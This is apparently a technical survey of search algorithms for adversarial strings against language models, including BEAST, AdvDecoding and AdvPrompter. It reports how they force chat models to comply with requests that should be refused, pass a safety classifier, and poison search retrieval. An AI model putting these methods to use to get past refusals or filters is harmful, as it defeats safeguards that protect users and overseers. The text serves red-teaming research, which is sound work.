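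Raising the sampling temperature would also make improbable tokens more likely to be sampled. At temperature 2, each token's weight is the square root of its probability. In the example above, this lowers `York` from 0.9 to 0.23 and raises each of the others from 0.001 to 0.0077. The search would then spend more of its evaluations on implausible text. Sadasivan and colleagues keep the temperature at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

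BEAST rarely proposes the gibberish that often minimises a target-forcing loss, which may be one reason its loss falls quickly and then levels off in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark.

When a string has to work in several settings, the model gives different next-token probabilities in each. Sadasivan and colleagues combine them by adding up the model's logits across the settings. Logits are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities from the different settings and rescaling. Suppose `water` has a probability of 0.2 in both of two settings, while `boats` has 0.39 in one and 0.01 in the other. The products are 0.04 and 0.0039, so the search is about ten times as likely to draw `water` first, although the two tokens have the same average probability.

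Adding logits also exaggerates any difference in token probability that the settings share. If one token is twice as probable as another in each of ten settings, it becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable in the combined distribution. Averaging the logits would keep the ratio at two. A search that adds logits therefore tries a narrower range of strings as the number of settings grows.

### Speed and success on models from 2023

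Sadasivan and colleagues tested the target-forcing loss on 100 requests that a chat model should refuse, using the opening of a compliant answer as the target for each. They sampled five responses per request and counted the request as a success if at least one response contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Without any added string, the chat model Vicuna-7B succeeded on 7% of the requests. The table shows its results with BEAST.

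| b and k | Time per request | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 seconds | 66% |
| 15 | 1 minute | 89% |
| 15 | 2 minutes | 96% |
| 15 | 2.65 minutes | 98% |

Building a complete 40-token string takes 2.65 minutes at the larger setting. If every round takes about the same time, the search has added roughly 15 tokens after one minute and 30 after two, so most of the successes need far fewer than 40 tokens. Over a full run, the larger setting scores 8,775 candidates and the smaller one 351. That is 25 times as many candidates in about 16 times the time, probably because a GPU is more efficient when it processes many strings at once.

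A response without a refusal phrase could still be useless, so the researchers showed each of 50 Vicuna-7B responses to five paid raters. The raters judged that the model had complied in 96% of cases, close to the 98% from the automatic test.

On LLaMA-2-7B, which its developers had trained more carefully to refuse, the success rate rose from 0% to 9% in one minute and 12% in two. Three of the seven models complied with at least 93% of the requests before any search, so we can learn little about BEAST from their scores of nearly 100%. Sadasivan and colleagues added GCG to the comparison in the conference version of their paper. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 58% of the requests in one minute and 92% in two, so BEAST led by 31 percentage points after one minute and 4 after two. These figures are historical, since all of the models are 2023-era.

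The researchers also built strings to work on ten requests at once. Again on Vicuna-7B, strings built with b = 15 succeeded on 95% of the requests used to build them and 84% of 80 new ones. With b = 10, the figures were 90% and 79%, so the wider beam helped about as much on new requests as on the original ones.

### Searching without a target

BEAST can also run when nobody has chosen an output in advance. In one experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues looked for strings that make a chat model's answers worse. They minimised

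L(x) = −exp(−(1/m) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where t₁, …, tₘ is an answer sampled from the model itself after input x. The exponential is the perplexity of that answer, and the minus sign means that the search maximises it. If the model gives every token of its answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11 and the loss is −1.11. If it gives every token 0.25, the loss is −4, so the search prefers that input. The answer is a random sample, so the same string can receive a different loss each time. In this experiment the scores are random as well as the proposals.

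This loss does not measure whether an answer is true, so the researchers tested that separately with questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that some people answer incorrectly. They searched for strings of 40 tokens with b = k = 9. Three paid raters per question compared the model's answers with a reference answer, and GPT-4-Turbo did the same.

| | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
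| Wrong answers to the question alone, human raters | 37% | 41% |
| Wrong answers with the string added, human raters | 52% | 53% |
| Wrong answers to the question alone, GPT-4-Turbo | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| Wrong answers with the string added, GPT-4-Turbo | 67% | 68.5% |
| Irrelevant answers with the string added, human raters | 22% | 2% |
| Irrelevant answers with the string added, GPT-4-Turbo | 54.5% | 40% |

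The human raters and GPT-4-Turbo agree that wrong answers became more common, by 12 to 21 percentage points. They disagree widely about relevance. GPT-4-Turbo rejected 40% of LLaMA-2-7B's answers as irrelevant, while the human raters rejected 2%. All of these comparisons use the question with nothing added as the baseline. Forty tokens of unoptimised text might also have confused the models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the search.

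The other experiment was on membership inference, which means working out whether a text was in a model's training data. A simple test classifies a text as training data if its perplexity is low. Another, Min-k% Prob, uses only the text's least probable tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues first extended each text by 25 tokens, using BEAST with b = k = 5 to minimise the perplexity of the whole, and then applied the tests to the extended text. (Their printed formula has a minus sign that would maximise the perplexity, but their description makes clear that they meant to minimise it.) They hypothesised that low-perplexity extensions are easier to find for texts that the model has trained on.

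This loss suits BEAST unusually well because the tokens that lower a text's perplexity most are those to which the model assigns the highest probability, and sampling proposes these most often.

The researchers used 100 passages from Wikipedia, some from before the models' training and some from after it. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. The extension raised the average AUROC over seven models from 58.6% to 59.9% for the perplexity test and from 56.4% to 59.1% for Min-k% Prob.

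These gains are small. If half of the 100 texts came from the training data, an AUROC near 59% would have a standard error of almost six percentage points for a single model, although some of that error cancels when both versions of a test use the same texts. Results also varied a lot between models. The extension raised Min-k% Prob from 50.8% to 60.3% on Pythia-6.9B, but lowered it from 69.7%, the best result in the comparison, to 58.3% on LLaMA-2-7B.

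### Guiding the beam with several scores

A string from BEAST may not make sense as a whole, even though each of its tokens is a plausible continuation. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, asked GPT-4o to rate the readability of BEAST's strings and of ordinary texts from 0 to 5. Sampling had given BEAST's strings low perplexity, but a readability threshold that flagged 80% of them flagged at most 5% of the ordinary texts.

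Ben-Tov and Sharif's own method, AdvDecoding, includes readability in the score. It is a beam search in which an auxiliary model proposes the tokens. This model reads an instruction followed by the string so far, and the search tries the k most probable next tokens. It then computes a weighted sum of several scores for each candidate and keeps the b candidates with the best totals.

For the readability score, a language model reads the candidate and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is readable. The score uses the logits z of the two answers:

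readability = (z_yes − z_no) / (z_yes + z_no)

With logits of 22 and 20, the score is 2/42, or about 0.05. If the first logit rises to 24, the score rises to 0.09, while the difference between the two answers' probabilities rises from 0.76 to 0.96. Zhang and colleagues report that scores based on probabilities changed too abruptly and gave worse results. However, subtracting 20 from both original logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the logit-based score from 0.05 to 1, so its scale depends on the model that supplies the logits.

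As a check on the readability score, three people rated texts generated at seven score levels, from −0.15 to 0.15, on a scale of 0 to 5. The average rating rose steadily from 1.55 to 4.22, with most of the increase below a score of 0.05. In the main experiments, the search caps the readability score at 0.05.

The other scores depend on the purpose. One, used in BEAST, is the perplexity of a target output, negated because lower is better. Another is the similarity between embeddings of whole texts, which are lists of numbers that a search engine can use to match documents to queries. Suppose the goal is a passage that a search engine returns for queries about calm lakes. One candidate has a readability of 0.09 and a similarity of 0.41 to the queries, while another has 0.04 and 0.44. The first wins by 0.50 to 0.48 without the cap, but capping readability at 0.05 lowers its total to 0.46, so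 the second wins. Once a passage reaches the cap, only the other score can raise its total.

Gradient-based methods have difficulty with a sum of scores from several models, because the models may divide text into different tokens, and converting text from one vocabulary to another is not differentiable. A beam search uses only the values of the scores, so it can pass each candidate to every model as text.

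As published, AdvDecoding makes no random choices when it proposes or selects tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the proposals as samples from the ten most probable tokens, but they also set k to 10, and ten different draws from ten tokens always include all of them. The token ranked eleventh is therefore never proposed, whereas BEAST would sometimes draw it. The instruction to the auxiliary model can partly make up for this. For example, "Write a sentence about lakes" could bring `lake` into the top ten.

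Zhang and colleagues tested the method on retrieval with b = 30, k = 10 and strings of 30 tokens, which took under two minutes per document. Their documents reached the top five results for 46% of test queries with one embedding model and 23.5% with another. An adapted version of BEAST reached 53% and 24%, but its documents were less readable. When the researchers only asked GPT-4o for passages that mentioned the relevant keyword many times, these reached the top five for just 6% of queries with the first model. An instruction can steer the proposals, but most of the effect still comes from the search.

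Another experiment combined conflicting goals. The researchers added strings to 200 requests that a chat model should refuse, and measured how often a separate safety classifier approved the input and the chat model also complied. With the classifier's score but not the target-forcing score, 79% of the inputs passed the classifier, but only 3.5% met both goals. Some of these strings made the request harmless, so the classifier correctly approved it. With the target-forcing score but not the classifier's, 3.5% again met both goals. With both scores, 30% did, compared with 35% for BEAST with the same two goals.

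## Choosing the surviving strings at random according to their loss

BEAST and AdvDecoding both keep the b candidates with the best scores. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) instead draw the survivors at random, favouring candidates with a lower loss. They want to train a language model that can write, within seconds, a string that makes a chat model comply with a given request. A search called AdvPrompterOpt finds good strings to use as training examples.

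The search uses three models. A proposer suggests tokens, the target model supplies a target-forcing loss, and a base model supplies a fluency penalty. The steps are:

1. Run the proposer on the fixed text, draw k different first tokens from its next-token probabilities, and compute the loss of each.
2. Draw b of these tokens at random, favouring those with a low loss. They form the beam.
3. Run the proposer on the fixed text followed by each string in the beam, and draw k different next tokens for each.
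4. Compute the loss of all b × k candidates.
5. Draw b of them by the same rule as in step 2.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the strings have n tokens, then return the string in the final beam with the lowest loss.

Paulus and colleagues set b to 4, k to 48 and n to 30, so four of 192 strings survive each full round. Cardoso and colleagues point out that in BEAST, the forward pass that scores a candidate also gives the probabilities of its next token. AdvPrompterOpt needs extra computation because it has to run a separate proposer to get those probabilities, but researchers can train the proposer without changing the target model.

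The target-forcing loss is the standard one, except that it divides the negative log-probability of the target's first token by 1, the second by 2, and so on. For "The lake is calm", with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, this lowers the loss from 5.52 to 2.49 and raises the first token's share from 13% to 28%. Paulus and colleagues weight the first tokens more heavily because they strongly influence the rest of the model's reply.

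### One selection at three temperatures

The search draws each survivor with probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the candidate's loss and T is a temperature. The textbook version of stochastic beam search applies the same rule to complete solutions, but it can pick the same solution more than once. AdvPrompterOpt draws without replacement, so the b survivors are all different.

Suppose four candidates have losses of 2.0, 2.1, 2.5 and 4.0, and two will survive. At temperature 1 their weights are 0.135, 0.122, 0.082 and 0.018, which add up to 0.358. The first candidate therefore has a 0.135 / 0.358 = 38% chance of being drawn first. The table gives this probability for each candidate, followed by the probability that it survives.

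| Loss | T = 0.1: drawn first | T = 0.1: survives | T = 1: drawn first | T = 1: survives | T = 10: drawn first | T = 10: survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 4.0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Selection can be close to deterministic even when the individual draws are not. At temperature 0.1, the first draw is still fairly random, but the same two candidates make up the beam 98% of the time, and their order doesn't affect the search.

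The odds between two candidates are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their losses. As T approaches zero, the candidate with the lower loss almost always comes first, even if the gap is small. At T = 0.01, the candidate with a loss of 2.0 is about 22,000 times as likely to come first as the one with 2.1, and the search is in effect an ordinary beam search (or greedy search, if b is 1). As T grows, all the weights approach 1, and each candidate's probability of surviving approaches 1/k, whatever its loss. The loss then matters only when the search picks the best string from the final beam.

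Only the gaps between losses matter, so adding 10 to every loss doesn't change the selection probabilities, but multiplying every loss by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the loss. For example, averaging the loss over a four-token target instead of summing it divides every gap by four, so a temperature of 1 has the same effect as a temperature of 4 with the summed loss.

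### Random survival as noise on the losses

Drawing survivors this way is the same as adding random noise to the losses and keeping the lowest. By the Gumbel-top-k theorem, a program can draw b candidates without replacement by adding independent Gumbel noise G to each value of −L/T and taking the b highest. Multiplying by −T turns this into taking the b lowest values of L − T·G. Here is one draw for the four candidates, with the same noise at two temperatures:

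| Loss | U | G = −log(−log U) | Noisy loss at T = 1 | Noisy loss at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 2.19 | 2.02 |
| 2.1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 0.68 | 2.32 |
| 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 3.63 | 3.96 |

At temperature 1, the candidates with losses of 2.5 and 2.1 survive, while at 0.1 the survivors are those with losses of 2.0 and 2.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28 × T, so the temperature roughly indicates how large a difference in loss the noise can outweigh.

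### Why the sampling guarantee fails

Kool and colleagues' stochastic beam search also adds Gumbel noise and keeps the b highest values. It provably returns an exact sample of complete strings without replacement. In AdvPrompterOpt, each round gives an exact sample from that round's candidates, but the final beam is not a sample from any simple distribution over complete strings.

The three-token tree from the first section shows why. On their own, `a`, `b` and `c` have losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0, and the best two-token string, `ca`, has a loss of 0.4. If a program could list all nine two-token strings and draw one with probability proportional to its weight, exp(−L), it would draw `ca` 59% of the time. To get the same result one token at a time, it would have to weight each first token by the sum of its completions' weights. For `c`, that is 0.670 + 0.017 + 0.020 = 0.71, or 62% of the total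 for all nine strings. AdvPrompterOpt gives `c` a weight of exp(−4.0) = 0.018, only 17% of the total for the three first tokens. With a beam of one, it would find `ca` 16% of the time.

A language model's own probabilities add up over completions automatically. Losses do not, and computing the correct sum would require scoring every completion.

A second problem is that AdvPrompterOpt draws new noise in every round, so a weak string needs favourable noise each time to survive. Carrying the noise over from a prefix to its extensions, as Kool and colleagues do, would fix this, but `c` would still start with 17% instead of 62%.

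However, a string's loss can fall as it grows. Once `c` has grown into `ca`, its loss is so low that it will almost certainly survive. Random selection therefore helps most when a high-loss prefix becomes a low-loss string within a round or two.

With a beam of two and all three continuations tried, an ordinary beam search on this tree always drops `c` and returns `bc`, with a loss of 1.9. Random selection at temperature 1 also makes nine evaluations. It returns `ca`, which has a lower loss, in 39% of runs, `bc` in 37%, and a string with a loss of 2.5 or more in the remaining 24%.

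Those poor results occur because the last round also draws its survivors at random and can discard the best string it has just scored. Keeping a record of the best string avoids this. BEAST does so, but AdvPrompterOpt, as published, chooses only from the final beam. With a record of the best two-token string, random selection would return `ca` in 41% of runs and `bc` in the other 59%, so in this tree it would never do worse than the ordinary search.

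### Resampling in sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo is an older family of methods that also extend partial solutions and randomly discard some of them. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) traces the family to the particle filters of the early 1990s and lists recent work that uses it to steer language models. The methods are designed to sample, and they work even when a partial string's score isn't the sum of its completions' scores. A typical target distribution gives each complete string x a probability proportional to p(x) · φ(x), where p is the language model's probability and φ is a nonnegative score such as exp(−L/T).

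The simplest way to approximate this distribution is importance sampling, which generates complete strings from the model and weights each by its φ. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) identifies the main weakness of this approach: the weights arrive only when the strings are complete, after the program has spent its computation on bad ones. Sequential Monte Carlo scores prefixes as well:

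1. Extend each string by one token sampled from the language model.
2. Multiply the string's weight by φ(new string) / φ(old string).
3. Draw a new set of strings from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and make all weights equal again.

If the tokens come from a different model, step 2 also includes a correction for the difference between the two models' probabilities.

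Step 2 uses the change in the score, whereas AdvPrompterOpt uses the whole loss in every round. Suppose two strings are equally probable under the model. One has losses of 4.0, 4.0 and 1.0 after three successive tokens, and the other has 2.5, 2.5 and 2.0. Multiplying the factors in step 2 cancels the intermediate scores and leaves only the final one, so at temperature 1 sequential Monte Carlo favours the first string by a factor of e^(2.0 − 1.0) = 2.7. If the search applies the whole loss each time, the losses add up to 9.0 and 7.0, and it favours the second string by a factor of roughly e² = 7.4. AdvPrompterOpt is therefore biased towards strings whose loss falls early, even if another string ends with a lower loss.

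*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that, because of this cancellation, the choice of prefix score affects how much the weights vary but not the distribution that the method approximates. This holds only if a prefix with a score of zero has no completion with a positive score. The exponential of a finite loss meets this condition because it is never zero.

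Step 3 draws with replacement, so a string with a high weight can appear several times in the new set, as *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes. The copies are useful because each samples its own next token, so they soon differ. But AdvPrompterOpt already gives each survivor 48 different continuations, so a second copy would add little.

Resampling too often makes the strings too similar, so programs commonly resample only when the weights have become very uneven. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) uses the effective sample size to decide when to resample. The usual estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after rescaling the weights to add up to 1. For the four candidates with losses from 2.0 to 4.0, the estimate is 3.2 at temperature 1 and 1.7 at temperature 0.1. A program that resamples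 when the estimate falls below half the number of strings, which is 2 here, would resample only at temperature 0.1.

The theoretical guarantee applies as the number of strings grows, so it is of little use for a beam of four. In the tree, extending `c` to `ca` multiplies its weight by e^(4.0 − 0.4), or about 37, which makes up for its low initial weight, but this can happen only if `c` has survived the earlier selection. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) warns that a badly chosen prefix score can quickly leave almost all the weight on a few strings.

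The remedy in that line of work is to train a second network to predict how promising a prefix is. Ideally, it would give `c` a score in line with its 62% share. However, the network must be small because the program runs it at every step, and the 2025 paper reports that training is difficult when the target distribution favours strings to which the language model assigns low probability. Strings that minimise a target-forcing loss often have low probability.

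### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing applies the same exponential rule to one complete solution at a time. It makes a small random change, always accepts it if the loss falls, and accepts an increase of Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). At temperature 1, it accepts an increase of 0.1 about 90% of the time and an increase of 2.0 about 14% of the time. At temperature 0.1, the probabilities fall to about 37% and two in a billion. The temperature starts high and falls gradually, so the search explores widely at first and rarely accepts increases in loss later.

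If the temperature falls slowly enough and every solution can be reached from every other, annealing finds a solution with the lowest possible loss with a probability that approaches 1. The required schedule is far too slow for practical use. No schedule could give AdvPrompterOpt the same guarantee, because it only appends tokens. Once the last string that begins with `c` has left the beam, the search can't produce another one, whereas annealing can change the first token at any time.

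AdvPrompterOpt uses the same temperature in every round. Lowering it as the search proceeds would make sense, because the loss of a short prefix is a poor guide to the losses of its completions, while the loss of a complete string is what the search is meant to minimise. In the three-token tree, a temperature of 1 in the first round and near zero in the second would have the same effect as recording the best string.

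### The published settings

It is unclear whether selection is random at all with the settings that Paulus and colleagues give in the 2024 version of their paper. They report a temperature of 0.6 for drawing tokens from the proposer. They use the same symbol for the temperature in the selection rule, but they don't state its value for that rule or mention rescaling the losses in either the main text or the appendix.

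The fluency penalty gives the losses an unusual scale. The penalty is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the string's tokens under the base model, and its weight λ is 100, or 150 when the target model is LLaMA-2-7B. Suppose two candidates have the same target-forcing loss and differ only in their last tokens, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.21 and 0.20. Their fluency terms differ by log(0.21/0.20) = 0.049, or 4.9 when multiplied by 100. The more fluent candidate is then 130 times as likely to be drawn first at temperature 1, and 3,400 times as likely at 0.6. If the formula is applied as written, selection is therefore nearly deterministic except between candidates that are almost tied.

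It would also make the target-forcing loss almost irrelevant. The less fluent candidate could match the more fluent one only by making the first token of the target 130 times as probable. Since the method finds strings that change the target model's output, the program probably scales the two terms differently from the printed formula.

The proposals use nucleus sampling with a printed threshold of 0.01, which is also puzzling. Nucleus sampling normally keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to the threshold and discards the rest. The most probable token alone almost always exceeds 0.01, so the search would have only one token to choose from when it needs 48 different ones.

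There is little evidence that random selection helps. Paulus and colleagues say that the greedy version, which keeps only the candidate with the lowest loss, often ends with a poor string, and that the beam brought "a significant improvement of solution quality", but they give no figures. The two versions differ in beam width and selection rule, so even a measured improvement could come from the width alone. A fair test of the randomness would compare their search with one that keeps the four candidates with the lowest loss.

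They do report an experiment in which using more beams gave no advantage, but it tested a different step. In that step, the trained proposer generates strings on its own, and beam search ranks them by the proposer's probabilities without computing a loss.

### Training the proposer on the strings it finds

The search depends heavily on its proposals, and AdvPrompter improves them by alternating between searching and training. The proposer starts as a copy of the base model, the version of LLaMA-2-7B without chat training. For each batch of eight requests, the program runs AdvPrompterOpt and stores the resulting strings in a buffer with 256 places, which gives priority to strings that succeeded and have a low loss. It then trains the proposer on samples from the buffer by minimising

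−log p(found string | request)

where p is the proposer's probability. This is how language models normally learn from text. The program makes eight such updates after each batch and goes through the training requests ten times, which takes about 16 hours on two GPUs for a target model with 7 billion parameters.

A small increase in a token's probability can make the search much more likely to try it. A token with probability 0.001 appears at least once in 48 independent draws about 5% of the time. If training raises its probability to 0.01, the chance rises to 38%. For a string that needs three such tokens in a row, the chance of proposing all three rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 18. The next search can find better strings, which become the next training examples. Pirnay and Grimm's route-building network learns from its own best solutions in a similar way.

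The proposer must also be able to learn to write each string, so Paulus and colleagues define the ideal training example as a string that has a low loss and is probable under the proposer. The selection rule includes only the loss. Sampling the candidates from the proposer ensures, at least approximately, that they are probable under it.

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvPrompterOpt with AutoDAN, an earlier method that also builds readable strings from left to right but uses gradients to shortlist tokens. AdvPrompterOpt found worse strings than AutoDAN when its proposer was untrained, but equally good or better ones later in training. They also replaced AutoDAN's shortlist with samples from the trained proposer, leaving its selection procedure unchanged, and tested this version on 20 requests. It was about ten times as fast as the original AutoDAN, with a similar or better success rate.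 Since this version doesn't select survivors at random, the speed-up must come from the proposals.

They also tried training the proposer without a search, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that has a model generate complete strings and rewards the good ones. This worked for a single request but not for the whole training set. They suggest this is because there are too many possible tokens at each step, about 32,000, and too few strings receive a reward. AdvPrompterOpt gets feedback after every token, so it can build a good string that the proposer would rarely generate in one attempt.

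The loop can still stall if the first searches find almost nothing worth learning. On LLaMA-2-7B, the hardest of the six target models, at least one of ten strings from the trained proposer succeeded on only 7.7% of new requests. Paulus and colleagues then repeated the training with a proposer that had first learned from strings found against an easier model, Vicuna-13B, and the figure rose to 46.1%. On the other five models, the same initial training changed the success rate by at most about seven percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. This initial training also added ten passes, so some of the gain on LLaMA-2-7B may come from longer training rather than better examples.

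## Estimating losses from samples and discarding candidates early

The target-forcing loss can be computed exactly for one fixed input and one fixed target. Other losses are averages over more cases than a search can check, so the search has to estimate them from a sample and rank candidates by those estimates. The ranking then depends partly on which cases happen to be sampled.

This happens when one string has to work on many inputs. Suppose someone wants a short instruction that makes a model sort customer reviews correctly, and has 10,000 reviews. Scoring a single candidate on all of them takes 10,000 evaluations, so a search that tries 225 candidates per round can only use a sample. It also happens when the loss depends on what the model writes, because the model can write something different each time. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens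 of Best Arm Identification*, allow for both. They define the performance of a prompt p as

μ(p) = E_X E_Y [s(X, Y)]

where X is a random input, Y is a response that the model samples after reading p and X, s is a score for that response, and E stands for an average. A loss works the same way, except that lower is better.

### How far off an estimate is

If the loss varies between samples with a standard deviation of s, the average of m independent samples has a standard error of s/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. With s = 0.5, four samples give a standard error of 0.25, 16 give 0.125 and 100 give 0.05.

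Evaluating new inputs usually lowers the standard error more than sampling extra responses to the same inputs. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.5 combines a deviation of 0.4 between inputs and one of 0.3 between responses to the same input (0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5²). Sixteen evaluations on 16 different inputs have a standard error of 0.125. Four responses to each of four inputs also take 16 evaluations, but the standard error is 0.21, because the four inputs may be unusually easy or hard and extra responses don't reduce that error.

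### Why the apparent best looks too good

Suppose 100 candidates all have a true loss of 2.0, and the search scores each on four samples with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a standard error of 0.25. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard errors below the mean. The candidate that appears best therefore has an estimated loss of about 2.0 − 2.51 × 0.25 = 1.37, although its true loss is 2.0, the same as the others.

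This selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. With the 225 candidates of one BEAST round, the lowest estimate would be about 1.30. Keeping the best string scored so far is harmless with exact losses, but it makes the bias worse here. Over the 4,275 candidates of a 20-token run, the lowest estimate would be about 1.09. In Sadasivan and colleagues' search for strings that worsen a model's answers, each loss came from a sampled answer, so every round favoured strings whose sampled answer happened to have high perplexity. Their human raters judged new answers separately, so the bias could have weakened the search but could not have inflated the error rates they reported.

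Real candidates differ in true loss, so choosing the one with the lowest estimate does help, though less than it appears to. Suppose the true losses of the 100 candidates vary around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, equal to the standard error. The lowest estimate will be about 1.11, but that candidate's true loss will be about 1.56, so only half of the apparent improvement is real. With 16 samples per candidate, the chosen one would have a true loss of about 1.44, closer to the average of 1.37 for the true best of 100.

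The same bias appears when people choose between search methods. In *Claudini*, a standard tuning program tried 100 settings for each of 25 existing methods on a fixed set of random-token targets. The best loss on those targets kept falling, but the loss on other random targets stopped falling.

### Shared inputs and fresh inputs

Scoring all candidates on the same inputs removes much of the noise from the comparison. Take two strings and four inputs:

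| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String A | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.13 |
| String B | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.95 |

String B is better on every input. But a search that scored A on inputs 1 and 3 and B on inputs 2 and 4 would get averages of 1.5 and 2.5 and keep A. If hard inputs are equally hard for both strings, scoring both on the same inputs cancels the noise that comes from the inputs. In the earlier example, only the deviation of 0.3 between responses would remain, and the standard error of the difference between two candidates, with four samples each, would fall from 0.35 to 0.21. Reaching 0.21 with separate inputs would take almost three times as many samples.

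Even when all candidates share the same inputs, the search can choose a string that happens to suit those inputs, so fresh inputs are needed to correct for this. If the search scores the apparent best of the 100 equal candidates on 16 new inputs, the new estimate averages 2.0 again. Some of the bias returns if the search uses the new inputs to choose again, since the lowest estimate among four survivors would average 1.87. A search can therefore score all candidates within a round on the same inputs, change the inputs between rounds, and measure the loss of the string it returns on reserved inputs that it never used to choose candidates.

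In practice, the size of the gap depends heavily on the amount of data. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to sort small photographs into ten categories. They built a short text for each category by repeatedly appending the token that gave the fewest errors on training images. With 20 training images per category, CLIP misclassified 2.0% of those images and 13.8% of new ones. With the full training set, the figures were 2.3% and 2.8%.

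Akinwande and colleagues also use a formula that limits this gap in advance. If a search chooses one of N strings by its error rate on m inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new inputs ≤ error on the sample + √((log N + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

The inequality holds for all N strings at once, so it applies however the search chooses among them. With 200 inputs and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.14 for 100 candidates and 0.72 for the 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. A related formula replaces log N with the chosen string's negative log-probability under a language model, plus small corrections. For 20 tokens with probabilities of about 0.05, the negative log-probability is 60, compared with 207 for log N, and the last term falls to 0.42. The guarantee is therefore stronger for strings that read like ordinary text.

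Both formulas give loose upper bounds on the error. For the texts built from 20 images per category, the language-model version gives a bound of 63%, while the measured error was 13.8%. The version that counts strings gives 168%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Both bounds hold only if CLIP was not trained on the images in question, which nobody outside its developers can check.

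### Successive halving

Giving every candidate the same number of samples wastes most of those samples on plainly bad strings. Successive halving gives each candidate a few samples, discards the worse half, and doubles the number of samples for the rest. With 64 candidates, it might run as follows.

| Round | Candidates | New samples each | Evaluations | Standard error of the round's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
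| 1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 256 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 256 | 0.09 |

The total is 1,024 evaluations. The last eight candidates have each received 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 samples, and giving all 64 candidates 60 samples each would take 3,840 evaluations.

Suppose one candidate has a true loss of 1.7 and the other 63 have 2.0. If halving ranks candidates using only each round's new samples and returns the best of the last eight, it finds the good candidate about 79% of the time. Spreading the same 1,024 evaluations evenly, 16 to each candidate, finds it 53% of the time. Using the full 3,840 evaluations, 60 to each candidate, would raise that to about 98%. More than half of halving's failures happen in the first round, which permanently discards the good candidate about 12% of the time because its four samples rank it in the worse half.

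A beam search has an easier task, because the good candidate only has to be among the b survivors. With b = 4, halving keeps it 83% of the time and the even split 79%, so halving loses most of its advantage. Discarding candidates early can still help if many of them are hopeless, but it helps less if the loss of an unfinished string is a poor guide to its final loss.

### Bandit selection inside a beam search

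Successive halving comes from research on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. In prompt search, each candidate is an arm, and pulling it means evaluating the candidate on one random example.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses such a method inside a beam search. Its algorithm, ProTeGi, revises complete instructions instead of appending tokens. A language model receives an instruction with examples on which the instruction failed, writes a criticism of it, and rewrites it to address the criticism. Paraphrasing adds further variants. The beam holds four instructions. In each of six rounds, every instruction yields eight randomly chosen successors, and a bandit method selects the four to keep.

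One of the bandit methods they tried is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. At each step it evaluates the candidate with the highest value of

average score so far + c · √(log t / N)

where t counts the steps, N is the number of evaluations that this candidate has had, and c sets the strength of the bonus for uncertainty. Pryzant and colleagues set c to 2. At step 100, a candidate with an average of 0.8 from 50 evaluations gets 0.8 + 0.61 = 1.41, and one with 0.6 from 10 evaluations gets 0.6 + 1.36 = 1.96. UCB evaluates the weaker-looking candidate next because so little is known about it. For a loss, the search would subtract the bonus and take the lowest value.

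They compared UCB with three other bandit methods, using the same total number of evaluations for each. UCB-E explores more than UCB. Successive rejects drops one candidate at a time instead of half of them. The table shows F1 scores, which combine how many positive cases a classifier finds with how often its positive answers are right. The tasks were recognising messages that try to break an AI system's rules and recognising false public statements.

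| Selection method | Rule-breaking, 25 evaluations per prompt | Rule-breaking, 50 | False statements, 25 | False statements, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
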